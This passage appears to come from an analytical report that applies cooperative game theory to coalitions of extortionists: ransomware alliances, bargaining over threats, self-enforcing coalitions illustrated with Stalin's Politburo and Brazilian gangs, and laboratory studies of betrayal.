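Two months later, in November, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) called the coalition "largely symbolic" and found no verified evidence that the groups had shared infrastructure or carried out joint attacks. It suggested that DragonForce wanted to attract affiliates and look influential.

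The number of victims doesn't show an effect either. Ransomware groups listed 1,592 new victims between July and September 2025, compared with 1,607 in the previous three months, but the announcement came too late in the third quarter to have changed the total much. Qilin did list about twice as many victims a month as it had at the start of the year, but it had been recruiting affiliates from RansomHub, a large group that closed in April. Ransomware as a whole was becoming less concentrated. Check Point Research counted a record 85 active groups, and the ten largest accounted for 56% of listed victims, down from 71% at the start of the year.

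Even a real alliance might not affect victims the way the Salvadoran pact did. A victim can't buy the decryption key from a rival group, so the groups compete mainly for affiliates. Qilin lets its affiliates keep 80% to 85% of each ransom, among the highest shares on offer. If the three groups agreed to offer 70%, affiliates would earn less and victims might pay the same as before.

An alliance could still raise ransoms by making the groups' promises to hand over the key more believable. Check Point Research notes that large groups have a reason to keep such promises because they have a reputation to protect, while small, short-lived groups have much less reason to. It links this to the low share of victims who pay, which it puts at 25% to 40%. A victim that doubts the promise will pay less. A company that would lose $1 million without its files should be willing to pay up to $950,000 if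 it is 95% sure of getting a working key, but only $600,000 if it is 60% sure.

Finding out whether an alliance had raised ransoms would require records of what victims paid, like those the Salvadoran distributor kept. Lists of victims would not be enough, because they may omit companies that paid. LockBit, for example, typically gives a victim 30 days before publishing its data, so a company that pays in time may never appear on the group's website.

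## Can threateners divide the proceeds so that no subgroup walks away?

Three gangs that could take more from a victim together than separately still have to agree on how to divide it. Suppose they can extract 60 in total, and any agreement they sign is binding, so a gang that has signed can't ask for more later or drop out. (Real gangs can't enforce agreements in court. This report later discusses the problem of keeping a coalition together without enforceable agreements.) Until they sign, any of them can leave the talks and make a separate agreement.

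*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A group blocks a proposed division if it could give each of its members more by acting alone. The core is the set of divisions that no group can block, and it may be empty.

Suppose any two of the gangs can extract the full 60 without the third. If all three propose to take 20 each, A and B can leave C out and take 30 each. C would then get nothing, so it can offer A 35 and keep 25, leaving B out. B can then offer C 30 and keep 30, and so on. No pair can gain by leaving only if every pair gets at least 60. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 180. That sum counts each gang twice, so the gangs would need at least 90 between them. They have only 60, so the core is empty.

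Now suppose it takes all three gangs to extract anything. No pair can gain by leaving, so any division that gives no gang a negative share is in the core. Even a split of 58, 1 and 1 is stable, so we can't use the core to predict which division the gangs will choose.

Suppose a pair can extract an amount p, between these extremes, without the third gang. The same counting shows that the core is empty if p is more than 40. If p is exactly 40, only the equal division is stable. If p is 30, a division is stable as long as no gang gets more than 30.

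One gang might also be indispensable, perhaps because it controls the only road. If A can extract 60 with either B or C, but B and C can extract nothing without A, the only stable division gives A everything. If B were due 5, A and C could leave B out and split the 5.

What a pair can gain by leaving also depends on what the others do next. In Vohra and Ray's example of four firms negotiating a cartel, if two firms leave, their profits depend on whether the other two stay together. Similarly, a gang left out by its partners might fight them. If the fighting would cost a breakaway pair 25 of its 60, it could keep only 35, so no pair or single gang would gain by leaving an equal division. The ability to spoil a deal can therefore protect a gang whose help the others don't need.

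### Bribes from the target

The target can also take part in these negotiations by paying a gang to stay out. Suppose the gangs are about to sign an agreement that gives each 20.

If all three gangs are needed, the target can break the coalition by bribing one of them with slightly more than 20, which saves the target almost 40. The other two could offer that gang a larger share to keep it, but they would have to give up some of their own. The target could then bribe whichever gang had the smallest share. In any division of 60 among three, the smallest share is at most 20, so the equal division is the hardest to break.

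If any two of the three gangs can extract 60, bribing one achieves nothing. The target has to bribe two, at a total cost of slightly more than 40.

Even that bribe may be too small. If one gang takes a bribe, the remaining two can split the 60 at 30 each, so a gang that expects another to accept will want more than 30. The target can avoid this by making each offer conditional on both gangs accepting. Each gang then compares the bribe with the 20 it would get if either refused.

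So the coalition whose division is stable is also the cheaper one to break from outside. A spare member protects the coalition against bribes because the others can carry on without any one gang, but for the same reason they are tempted to leave somebody out. If there are n gangs with equal shares and any m of them are enough, the target has to bribe n − m + 1 of them, at a total cost just above

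60 × (n − m + 1)/n.

With five gangs of which any three are enough, the target has to bribe three of them with slightly more than 12 each, about 36 in total. The core is empty whenever m is less than n.

### The price of a threat

So far the target has paid either 60 or a bribe, without bargaining over the amount. Nash (1953) developed a theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* for two parties who can threaten each other and negotiate. Each declares what it will do if the talks fail. They then agree on the plan with the largest total payoff and, if they can pay each other freely, split the gain from avoiding a breakdown equally.

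Suppose a threatener can inflict a loss of 3 on the target at no cost to himself. If talks fail, he gets 0 and the target gets −3. If they agree, their payoffs add up to 0, because a payment only moves money from one to the other. Agreement therefore leaves them better off by 3 in total. They split this gain equally, so the target pays 1.5.

This is half of what the threatener could take with a final demand, because the target can now hold out for better terms, and the threatener gets nothing unless they agree.

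The cost of punishing also matters more than it did before. If punishment costs the threatener 1, a breakdown leaves him with −1 and the target with −3. Avoiding the breakdown gains them 4 in total, which they split equally, so the target pays only 1. If punishment costs the threatener 3 or more, the threat gains him nothing. Nash's target can use the threatener's wish to avoid punishing to lower the payment, while the target in Schelling's example of the two cars could only give in or refuse.

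With more than two parties, the theory also needs a measure of how much each possible coalition's threats are worth. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, trace how this measure developed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured a coalition's strength by the total payoff it could guarantee its members, whatever everyone else did. By this measure, the threatener is equally strong whether punishment costs him 0 or 1, because he can guarantee himself 0 by not punishing. Lloyd Shapley, who used the measure to value each player's position, noticed that it did not distinguish threats that hurt only the victim from threats that hurt both sides.

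In 1963, John Harsanyi replaced that measure with one based on Nash's theory. It defines a coalition's threat power as the largest lead in total payoff that the coalition can guarantee over everyone else, even if they all join forces against it. Sakurai (1990), in *Modeling Strategic Threats*, compared the two measures in an experiment and found that Harsanyi's described the results significantly more accurately. This supports counting what a threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, but it doesn't show that people divide money exactly as the theory predicts.

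A party's value is an average of the threat powers of the coalitions that contain it. Let d(S) be the threat power of coalition S. With n parties, we average d(S) over all the coalitions of one size that include party i, do this for every size from 1 to n, and then average the results:

value of i = (1/n) × Σₖ (average of d(S) over coalitions of size k that include i).

*Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) shows that this is the only formula for calculating values from coalitions' threat powers that meets a short list of conditions. Their 2021 paper derives it from five conditions on the original game. The values must add up to the largest total payoff available, and interchangeable parties must get the same value. A party that affects nobody and has nothing at stake must get zero. When two unrelated games are combined, each party's value must be the sum of its values in the two.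 Finally, if every coalition's threat power is zero, every party's value must be zero. Anyone who rejects the formula must therefore reject at least one of these conditions. Roger Myerson's *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* instead lets every set of players choose a joint threat, and also arrives at a rule closely related to Shapley's.

### Two threateners, three kinds of punishment

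Suppose A can inflict a loss of 3 on the target and B a loss of 2, and neither loses anything by doing so. A alone has a threat power of 3, because it can leave the others 3 worse off than itself. A and the target together have a threat power of −2, because B can still inflict 2 on the target. The first column of figures gives every coalition's threat power. The other two columns cover cases in which the total punishment is still 5 but the threateners don't control separate parts of it.

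| Coalition | A can inflict 3 and B can inflict 2 | Inflicting 5 takes both | Either can inflict the full 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Target | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and target | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| B and target | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the punishments are separate, A's threat power alone is 3. The two-member coalitions that include A have threat powers of 5 and −2, which average 1.5, and the coalition of all three has a threat power of 0. A's value is the average of 3, 1.5 and 0, which is 1.5. The corresponding figures for B are 2, 1 and 0, so its value is 1. For the target they are −5, −2.5 and 0, so it loses 2.5.

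If A and B merged, they would become one threatener with a power of 5 facing one target. By Nash's rule they would get half of 5, or 2.5, which is what they already had. Merging changes nothing because each can carry out its own threat without the other.

When both threateners are needed to inflict 5, each has figures of 0, 2.5 and 0, for a value of 5/6. Together they get 5/3, and merging raises this to 5/2. Before the merger, A and B were weak despite their serious joint threat, because the target could protect itself completely by reaching an agreement with either one.

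Suppose either threatener can inflict the full damage of 5, and a second attack would add nothing. Each then has figures of 5, 0 and 0, which average to a value of 5/3. Their combined value is 10/3, but merging lowers it to 5/2. If they stay separate, the target has to satisfy both, because either can still inflict the full damage after the target has made peace with the other, whereas after a merger the target needs only one agreement.

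The same method can be applied to the three gangs, if we suppose that they can inflict a loss of 60 at no cost and that the target can now bargain:

| Gangs needed to inflict the loss | Gangs the target must bribe | Gangs' total value if separate | Their value if merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| Any two | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Any one | 3 | 45 | 30 |

Coalition members get more when the coalition is harder to break with bribes. When any two gangs are needed, each gang has a value of 10, even though any two could do better by leaving out the third. Kohlberg and Neyman describe the value as an assessment of each player's position before the game begins, so the gangs may not all accept it as a division.

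### Officials who can block many people

Kohlberg and Neyman apply the value to officials who could demand bribes. Suppose an official has to approve or refuse a large number of equally valuable projects all at once. A coalition of the official and a share x of the applicants would approve the projects only if x was more than a half. Its threat power, as a fraction of the projects' total worth, would then be its own share minus the other applicants' share, or x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1. If x was smaller, the coalition would do better to refuse everything, which gives a threat power of 0. The average over all values of x from 0 to 1 is 1/4, so the official's position is worth 25% of the total.

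He could get 50% if he were able to approve or refuse each project separately, because he would be bargaining with each applicant alone. Threatening to refuse every project is weaker, since that would also hurt any applicants who have sided with him. If he could approve only one project out of many, he could make the applicants compete for approval. With nine equally valuable projects, his share under the value would be 90% of what the approved project is worth.

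Two officials who can each block everything have a joint value of about 42%, compared with 25% for one official. If they can block only by refusing together, their joint value is 1/12, or about 8%. Merging the offices into one would therefore reduce bribes in the first case and increase them in the second, as with A and B.

Penalties for officials who refuse without a good reason can reduce these figures considerably. An earlier working paper, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), considers an official who expects a penalty equal to a fraction c of the output his refusal destroys. The value of his position is then multiplied by (1 − c)². If c is a half, it falls from 25% of the total to about 6%. The penalty makes the threat expensive to carry out and reduces the number of coalitions in which refusing is worthwhile.

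### Why price-setting gives a different answer

Either of the two officials can block a project, just as either of the barons with chains across the same river can stop the merchant. But merging reduces the officials' earnings, whereas it increased the barons'.

The barons gained because merging brought back merchants whom their separate tolls had kept at home. The bargaining value assumes that everyone reaches the agreement with the highest total payoff, so no worthwhile trip or project is lost. Under that assumption, a merger has no losses to recover and changes only who could side with whom if talks broke down.

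Which theory applies depends on how the threateners collect. Officers who charge hundreds of passing truckers are closer to the barons, since a driver can't negotiate a contract with every officer on the road. A few gangs negotiating with one large company are closer to the bargaining model, provided they can enforce an agreement. Kohlberg and Neyman accept that a model could drop the bargaining model's assumption of efficiency, and mention earlier work by Ray and Vohra and by Eric Maskin.

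### Do unused threats count?

Even if agreements bind, theorists disagree about whether a coalition's threat should affect the division when the coalition would gain nothing by carrying it out. Suppose three gangs can extract 60 together, A and B could extract 30 without C, and no other pair could extract anything. The averaging formula, applied to the gangs but not the target, gives A and B 25 each and C 10. A and B get more than C because they could extract 30 without C, even though they would be worse off if they left C out.

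Vohra and Ray extend Nash's theory in another way, by treating a coalition's threat only as a limit on which divisions are possible. When the gangs are otherwise in the same position, they divide the money equally unless some group would do better by leaving. A and B would get only 15 each by leaving, so their threat has no effect and everyone gets 20. If A and B could extract 50 without C, they would leave rather than accept 20 each, so the solution would give them 25 each and C the remaining 10.

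Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in 1989, after studying individual bargainers in experiments, that a bargainer's threat to take an outside offer is believable only if the offer is better than what he would get by staying. Vohra and Ray quote this argument, which also seems to apply to two gangs deciding whether to leave a coalition. A threat to punish the target is different, because it is a threat to make the target worse off, and the threatener may have no better offer elsewhere.

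### Threats and agreements that may not bind

The bargaining values assume that each party will do what it threatened if talks fail. In a slightly simplified version of an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, one party can either leave things as they are, which gives it 1 and the other party 5, or reduce both to 0. In equilibrium it leaves things alone, since it would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. The bargaining value gives each party 3, so the other party pays the threatener 2. Kohlberg and Neyman say that negotiators can't ignore such a threat, but a target that knows the threatener can't commit to carrying it out has good reason to ignore it.

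*Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) extends Nash's model to let players choose whether to commit to a threat, since commitment is in principle voluntary. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining as a process over time, both with and without commitment. They obtained the standard models' results only by adding further assumptions, which they conclude were implicit in the standard analysis.

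Nash's two-stage game has many equilibria. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) formalise a suggestion by Nash about which one to select. This strengthens the case for Nash's solution once the parties have committed themselves to their threats, but the two-stage game still requires the parties to make that commitment.

It is also unclear how to extend the values to several threateners who meet the same target repeatedly. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) studies two natural ways. One adds up each coalition's threat power over the whole future, and the other recalculates the values at every stage. The two methods always give the same values with two players but can give different ones with more. In simulated games, they usually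 ranked the players' strength in the same order but sometimes gave very different payments.

The agreements must also be binding. Nash assumed that the parties' joint plan was enforceable. With powers of 3 and 2, the target pays A 1.5 only if A can commit to not demanding more later. The calculation also allows the target to form a coalition with B against A, which would require a victim and one of its extortionists to trust each other. If B could take the target's money and then help A anyway, the target would have little reason to pay B for its support. When the punishment requires both threateners, the target loses only 5/3 because it can win one of them over, so it has the most to lose if such agreements can't be enforced.

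## Can a coalition of threateners last without enforceable agreements?

Suppose three gangs, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. They share a fixed income from extortion in proportion to their power, and nothing binds them to keep sharing it. A and B have a combined power of 7, enough to drive out C and split the income two ways. But B is stronger than A and could then drive A out too. A expects this, so it won't help B against C. Every other pair also has a weaker member that would be driven out next, so all three gangs stay in the coalition.

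*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) builds a theory of ruling cliques on this reasoning. In its model, members can't make binding promises not to expel one another, and anyone they expel can never rejoin. A subgroup is winning if it has more than half of the coalition's total power. A coalition is self-enforcing if none of its winning subgroups is self-enforcing.

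The definition refers to itself, so we apply it to small coalitions first. A coalition of one is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to expel. A pair of unequal members is not self-enforcing, because the stronger has more than half the power and can expel the weaker. A group of three is self-enforcing unless one member is stronger than the other two together.

When more than one self-enforcing subgroup could take over, the one with the least total power does. Any two winning subgroups have at least one member in common, because each has more than half the power, and that member gets a larger share of the income in the less powerful group.

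### Whom a coalition expels

| Members' powers | Who remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 4 | The stronger has more than half |
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | Any pair would break up |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | These three have 12 out of 22 and would hold together |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | If 2, 4 and 7 expelled 10, then 7 would have more than half |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five | If the others expelled 20, then 10 would be next |

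When a gang with a power of 10 joins the first three, it is the strongest but can't find reliable partners. It would have more than half the power in any group with two of the others, so they prefer to stay together and expel it. If the four gangs have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the other three expel the weakest, because the gangs with 4 and 7 can together resist the one with 10, but those with 2 and 4 could not resist the one with 7.

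More power can therefore make a member less safe. If the gang with 10 permanently gave up enough weapons to reduce its power to 4.5, it could form a self-enforcing group with the gangs that have 3 and 4, and they would expel the gang with 5. It would also be safe with a power of 13, because it could then rule alone.

The coalition of five lasts only while all its members are alive. If any of the four weaker members dies, the strongest member, with power 20, has more than half of the remaining power and expels the rest. If the strongest member dies, the three weakest expel the member with power 10.

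When members have nearly equal powers, whether the coalition lasts depends on how many members it has. A group of three is stable, but in a group of four, three members can expel the fourth. Groups of five or six also shrink to three. A group of seven is stable because any three members have less than half the power, and a subgroup of four, five or six would break up again. The stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each being twice the previous size plus one. (If the powers were exactly equal, a subgroup with half the power could not expel the rest, and the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.) A stable group of three should therefore be wary of admitting a fourth member of similar strength.

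### Requiring a larger majority

A coalition might try to protect its members by requiring more than a simple majority for an expulsion. This makes expulsions harder, but it also makes smaller groups more durable, and members are more willing to join a plot if they expect the surviving group to last. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the effect depends on the exact rule:

| Share of power needed to expel | Who remains |
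|---|---|
| More than 50% | 3, 4, 5 |
| More than 58% | 3, 4 |
| More than 60% | 4, 5 |
| More than 65% | 3, 5 |
| More than 80% | 3, 4, 5 |

For example, if three members have power 3, 4 and 5, and expelling one requires 58% of the coalition's total power, the two weaker members together have just enough to expel the strongest. The weakest member can safely agree to this, because its partner would then hold only 57% of the pair's power, too little to expel it. Under a simple majority rule, 57% would be enough, so the weakest member would refuse. The coalition keeps all its members if the requirement is either low enough that no pair would last or high enough that no pair can expel the third member.

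### When expulsion is worth it

The theory assumes that a smaller coalition has just as much income to divide, but threateners may collect less after losing a member. If the three gangs can together inflict a loss of 12 on a target and so take 12 from it, A's share is 3. If A and B expel C, they can take only 7, of which A still gets 3, so A gains nothing even if B never turns on it. A coalition of threateners is therefore safest when it needs every member's punishment power. It is less safe when the target would pay two gangs as much as three, or when the remaining gangs can take over the expelled gang's gunmen.

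Members also have to care enough about the future. Suppose the income is fixed and expulsions happen a year apart. By helping B expel C, A raises its share from 25% to 43% for one year and then gets nothing. If A discounts future income at a constant yearly rate, it will refuse only if it values next year's income at more than about 42% of this year's. A gang leader who expects to be dead or in prison soon might take the bigger share now.

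### Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues use the five-member example to interpret the history of Stalin's Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. Stalin corresponds to the member with a power of 20. In the late 1930s, after the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, he had many current and former Politburo members shot. Another purge followed the death of Andrei Zhdanov in 1948. When Stalin died in March 1953, the security chief Lavrenti Beria seemed the strongest of the survivors, corresponding to the member with a power of 10. His colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December.

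Beria's fall fits the theory well, since a group of weaker men united against the strongest. The suicides fit less well. Tomsky killed himself in August 1936, six years after he lost his seat on the Politburo, so his death can hardly have changed the balance of power there. Stalin had the former Politburo members Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev shot that same month, before Ordzhonikidze died.

The theory also predicts that Stalin would expel everyone after the death of a weaker member. When Ordzhonikidze died in February 1937, eight full members remained besides Stalin. Stalin had Stanislav Kosior and Vlas Chubar shot, and the other six kept their seats. The prediction fits better if losing power counts as expulsion. In *Master of the House* (2009), a history based on Soviet archives, Oleg Khlevniuk describes how the Politburo ceased to lead collectively and became subordinate to Stalin.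 But the purge after Zhdanov's death was again narrower than the theory predicts. Nikolai Voznesensky was the only Politburo member shot, while Beria and Georgy Malenkov gained influence.

The group that remained after Beria's fall is a further test, since it should have been stable but lasted about four years. In June 1957, a majority of the committee, by then called the Presidium, tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev. He appealed to the much larger Central Committee, which instead expelled Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich. Power in the Soviet Union therefore depended partly on people outside the committee, whom the example leaves out. The three expelled men all lived for decades afterwards, so plotting had also become less dangerous.

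The powers in the example are illustrative, and nobody measured the real ones before the events. If Beria's power were 13 instead of 10, the same theory would predict that he would expel everyone else. A fair test would need a measure of each member's power from before anyone knew who would win, such as the number of troops or officials he controlled.

There is broader evidence that dictators have good reason to fear their associates. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The estimate doesn't show whether the plotters formed the groups that the theory predicts. Egorov and Sonin also note that in many authoritarian regimes, factions keep one another in check because none can defeat the others.

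### Two other models of rule by force

Other models of rule by force reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what power is and who can combine it. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) ranks everyone by strength and lets a stronger person take anything from a weaker one at no cost. Each person can use only a limited amount. In equilibrium, nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or that belongs to someone weaker. People choose in order of strength, each from what the stronger ones have left.

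Piccione and Rubinstein prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Under standard assumptions about people's preferences, there is only one, and it is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. A division can be efficient even if the weakest person starves. Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise, intended to make readers notice what economics courses imply about markets, so treating it as a full theory of criminal gangs would be unfair.

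The article also leaves out coalitions. Suppose A, B and C again have powers of 3, 4 and 5, there are 12 sacks of grain, and nobody can use more than 8. C takes 8, B takes the other 4, and A gets nothing. If A and B could join forces, they could rob C and both gain. The article's predictions therefore depend on people acting alone. In his concluding comments, Piccione says early work on extending the model suggested that coalition stability was "a subtle issue".

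In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) lets any coalition rob a weaker one. The coalition again loses nothing by robbing and always succeeds. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth, so robbers become stronger with each robbery. The core contains very few divisions, because almost any distribution of wealth leaves someone weak enough to rob. With 12 sacks, it contains only the divisions in which one person owns everything or two people have 6 sacks each.

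Jordan therefore uses stable sets, which contain more divisions. A stable set is a collection of divisions in which no coalition can force a move from one member to another, but some coalition can force a move from any division outside the set to one inside. With three people and 12 sacks, the stable set also includes divisions in which one person has 6 sacks and the others have 3 each.

This is stable, even though the person with 6 sacks could easily rob either of the others if nobody helped the victim. If he robbed one of them, he would have 9 sacks and could then rob the last person, who has 3. The last person can foresee this and helps the first victim. Together they have 6 sacks, as much as the robber, so he can't beat them. As with the three gangs, the fear of being next protects a weaker party, but here it makes people defend one another instead of refusing to join a plot.

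The three models give different results for the same three people:

| Model | What gives people power | How A, B and C divide 12 sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Fixed powers of 3, 4 and 5, which they can combine | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Piccione and Rubinstein | A fixed ranking, with no coalitions | 0, 4 and 8, if nobody can use more than 8 |
| Jordan | Their wealth, starting at 3, 4 and 5 | 6 each for any two, or 3, 3 and 6 |

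Jordan's model allows more than one result because any two of the three can rob the third, and C can also take a sack from B without help. The theory doesn't predict which result will happen.

Whether a coalition lasts also depends on what happens when only two players are left. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) studies a version in which a robbery succeeds if more people gain from it than lose. With three players, two end up with half each and the third gets nothing. That pair lasts because neither player outnumbers the other. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the same pair would fail because one is usually stronger. So two gangs that have driven out a third can coexist if neither can defeat the other. With four players, or any larger even number, no stable set treats all the players alike.

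### Using the group's punishments for private gain

A coalition of threateners that stays together may still lose money to its own members. Suppose several gangs agree to attack any shopkeeper who refuses to pay one of them. A collector can demand an extra payment for himself and threaten to tell his partners that the shopkeeper refused to pay if he doesn't get it. His partners weren't there and may not know whether to believe him or the shopkeeper.

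*The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) studies this problem in lawful relationships. In the model, an employer deals with a series of workers, each of whom sees only his own dealings with her. A worker decides how hard to work, and the employer then decides how much to pay. The worker can send a message to later workers, who may refuse to work to punish her for underpaying him.

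Honest reports from workers about whether they were paid can keep everyone cooperative. Suppose a job is worth 10 to the employer, doing it costs the worker 4, and the wage is 5. The employer could save 5 by not paying, but after a bad report she would lose the gains from many later jobs. If those gains are worth 45 to her, she pays.

But a worker can do nothing and threaten to send the bad report unless the employer pays him 4.9. She would rather pay 4.9 than lose 45. He is 3.9 better off than if he had done the job for 5, so every worker has a reason to shirk. The employer then gains nothing from later jobs, so a bad report no longer hurts her and she stops paying. Barron and Guo prove that in every equilibrium of their basic model, nobody works or gets paid.

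They call the largest loss that a worker can impose with a report his leverage. Cooperation fails because he has the same leverage whether he works or shirks. One remedy is to investigate the worker, and to ignore his report unless the investigation suggests that he did the job. Suppose it does so 80% of the time if he worked and 30% of the time if he shirked. If a report that counts can cost the employer L, he can demand 0.8L after working and 0.3L after shirking. He will work if

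0.8L − 4 ≥ 0.3L,

which means that L must be at least 8. At that level, the employer pays 6.4 for a job that costs the worker 4. The remaining 2.4 is what he could have extorted by shirking. If the investigation wrongly favoured a shirker only 10% of the time, L would need to be only about 5.7, and the worker would keep about 0.6 above the cost of his work.

Investigating whether the employer paid usually doesn't help, since it doesn't show whether the worker deserved the money. A coalition of gangs may be better off here. If it charges every shop a fixed fee, proof of payment refutes a false report of nonpayment. False reports are harder to refute when each collector can set his own demand or claim that the shopkeeper insulted him.

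Long-term relationships can also help, because an employer can make a worker worse off later if he tries to extort her. Barron and Guo model this as a choice between good and bad relations after each job. If good relations are worth 2 more to each side than bad ones, that difference can support work that costs up to 6, three times as much. Relations can turn bad after the worker shirks or the employer refuses to pay for good work, but they can stay good when she refuses to pay a shirker.

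Some Airbnb hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and discouraged refund requests by posting scathing reviews of guests who complained. eBay sellers similarly threatened dissatisfied buyers with bad reviews. Barron and Guo also discuss a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, where workers in the 1980s got away with absenteeism and drug use by threatening to file formal grievances. These cases show that people misuse group punishments. But the platforms survived, and Barron and Guo don't expect every member of a real group to become an extortionist.

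Even limited misuse reduces the joint income of a coalition of gangs. If the gangs can inflict a loss of 10 but a shopkeeper expects a collector to demand another 2 for himself, the coalition can safely demand only 8. The collector keeps the extra 2, while everyone who shares the joint income bears the loss. If he reports the shopkeeper even after getting the money, the shopkeeper has less reason to pay anyone.

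### The break between the PCC and Comando Vermelho

Brazil's two best-known criminal organisations, Comando Vermelho (CV) and the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), kept the peace with each other for about two decades. CV grew out of a prison in Rio de Janeiro state in the 1970s, and prisoners in São Paulo state founded the PCC in 1993. Both made much of their money from drugs, so their alliance is evidence more about trust between criminals than about joint extortion.

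The PCC and CV broke with each other in 2016. In a letter that circulated that year, the PCC said it had sought talks with CV for three years. It complained that CV members had attacked its people without punishment and that CV had allied with the PCC's enemies in other states. Prisoners from the two sides began killing each other in northern Brazil in October. In January 2017, a gang allied with CV led a massacre of 56 prisoners in Manaus, many of them linked to the PCC. The PCC killed about 30 prisoners in Boa Vista a few days later, and another massacre near Natal killed 26.

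The theory of self-enforcing coalitions predicts that a pair will fail when one member can defeat the other, so it doesn't explain why this one lasted so long. It probably lasted because the two organisations had their main bases in different states, so for years neither had much to gain by attacking the other. That changed as the PCC recruited prisoners across the country and both groups sought control of smuggling routes. Their alliances with regional gangs also meant that a local quarrel could involve them both. Bruno Paes Manso and Camila Nunes Dias describe the PCC's expansion and the war in *A Guerra* (2018).

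The aftermath fits the theory poorly too. The theory predicts that the stronger group would eliminate the weaker, but both survived. Fighting drains a gang's resources, and winning in a São Paulo prison doesn't give it control of a Rio neighbourhood. Brazilian newspapers reported a truce between the two in February 2025 and its end that April.

The number of deaths caused by the break is hard to determine. Brazil's official homicide count rose about 5%, from 62,517 in 2016 to 65,602 in 2017, then fell to 57,956 in 2018, although the rivalry continued. The two gangs in El Salvador that made a pact in 2016 kept their separate territories, which may have made the pact easier to maintain, but two cases are too few to show that separate territories make alliances last.

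### Betrayal in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the rewards for betrayal while keeping other conditions the same. In *Brothers in Arms* (2013), Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath studied contests between a single player and an alliance of two. Both sides spent money to improve their chance of winning a prize. If the allies won, they shared the prize equally in some contests and had to fight each other for it in others.

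In the standard theory of such contests, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. An ally spends less than a lone player because he would get only part of the prize and would rather his partner paid. The theory predicts that the allies will win a third of the time if they will share the prize peacefully, but only a fifth of the time if they will fight each other over it afterwards and spend half its value doing so.

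Ke and colleagues found that allies free-rode on each other much less than the theory predicts. The prospect of later fighting each other did not discourage them from spending heavily against the common enemy. But once they had won, their solidarity quickly weakened or disappeared. This is a bad sign for a coalition of threateners united mainly by a shared rival.

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), the same researchers let victorious allies choose whether to share or fight. Allies fought more often when sharing would give them unequal amounts or when one had contributed more to the victory. They could also declare in advance that they would not attack each other, but these non-binding declarations did not make peace more likely. The three gangs in the theory stay together because each plot would endanger one of the plotters, and a promise would not change that danger.

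People can also turn on a member of their own group without any earlier quarrel. In Klaus Abbink and Gönül Doğan's *How to Choose Your Victim* (2019), each member of a group could name another member or nobody. If everyone else named the same person, that person lost their money and the others gained. In repeated play, groups often agreed on a victim even when the gains were modest, and did so more often when the gains were larger. Abbink and Doğan found no evidence that people joined in because they feared becoming the victim.

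Members were equally likely to pick richer and poorer victims, but differences in wealth helped them agree on someone, as did differences in the colours the researchers had assigned them. The theory of self-enforcing coalitions predicts the victim from the members' powers alone, while real groups may choose whoever stands out. The game is not a direct test of the theory, because its members had equal power and needed everyone except the victim to agree.

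Some people seem to dislike being betrayed more than they dislike losing the same amount by chance. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) let participants choose between a safe option, which paid them and another person $10 each, and a risky one. The risky option paid each person $15 if it went well, but if it went badly, the participant got $8 and the other person got $22. Someone who cared only about their own average payoff would take the risk if the chance of a good result was at least 2/7, or about 29%.

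Participants on average wanted a 32% chance of success when a random draw decided the result, but a 54% chance of fair sharing when the other person decided. Later experiments have not always found such a strong aversion to betrayal. If it is common among threateners, coalitions will be harder to form than the theory suggests, but so will plots within them, since plotters also have to trust one another.

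*The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012), by John Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and colleagues, reports more encouraging results from repeated dealings. Groups of three played the same game for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, players could accept another player as their agent, who then divided the group's earnings. The agent did not have to be fair, and the players differed in how much they could earn in smaller coalitions.

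Players chosen as agents often kept more for themselves in a single round, but the others tended not to choose a selfish agent again. Over all the rounds, equal division fit the earnings of about 80% of the groups better than the other theories tested, even though some players were stronger than others. The players could punish a greedy agent only because he was still there in the next round and needed their votes. A partner can't punish a gang this way if it has already killed him or no longer needs him.

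## What if the threateners are only possible beings, and there are many of them?

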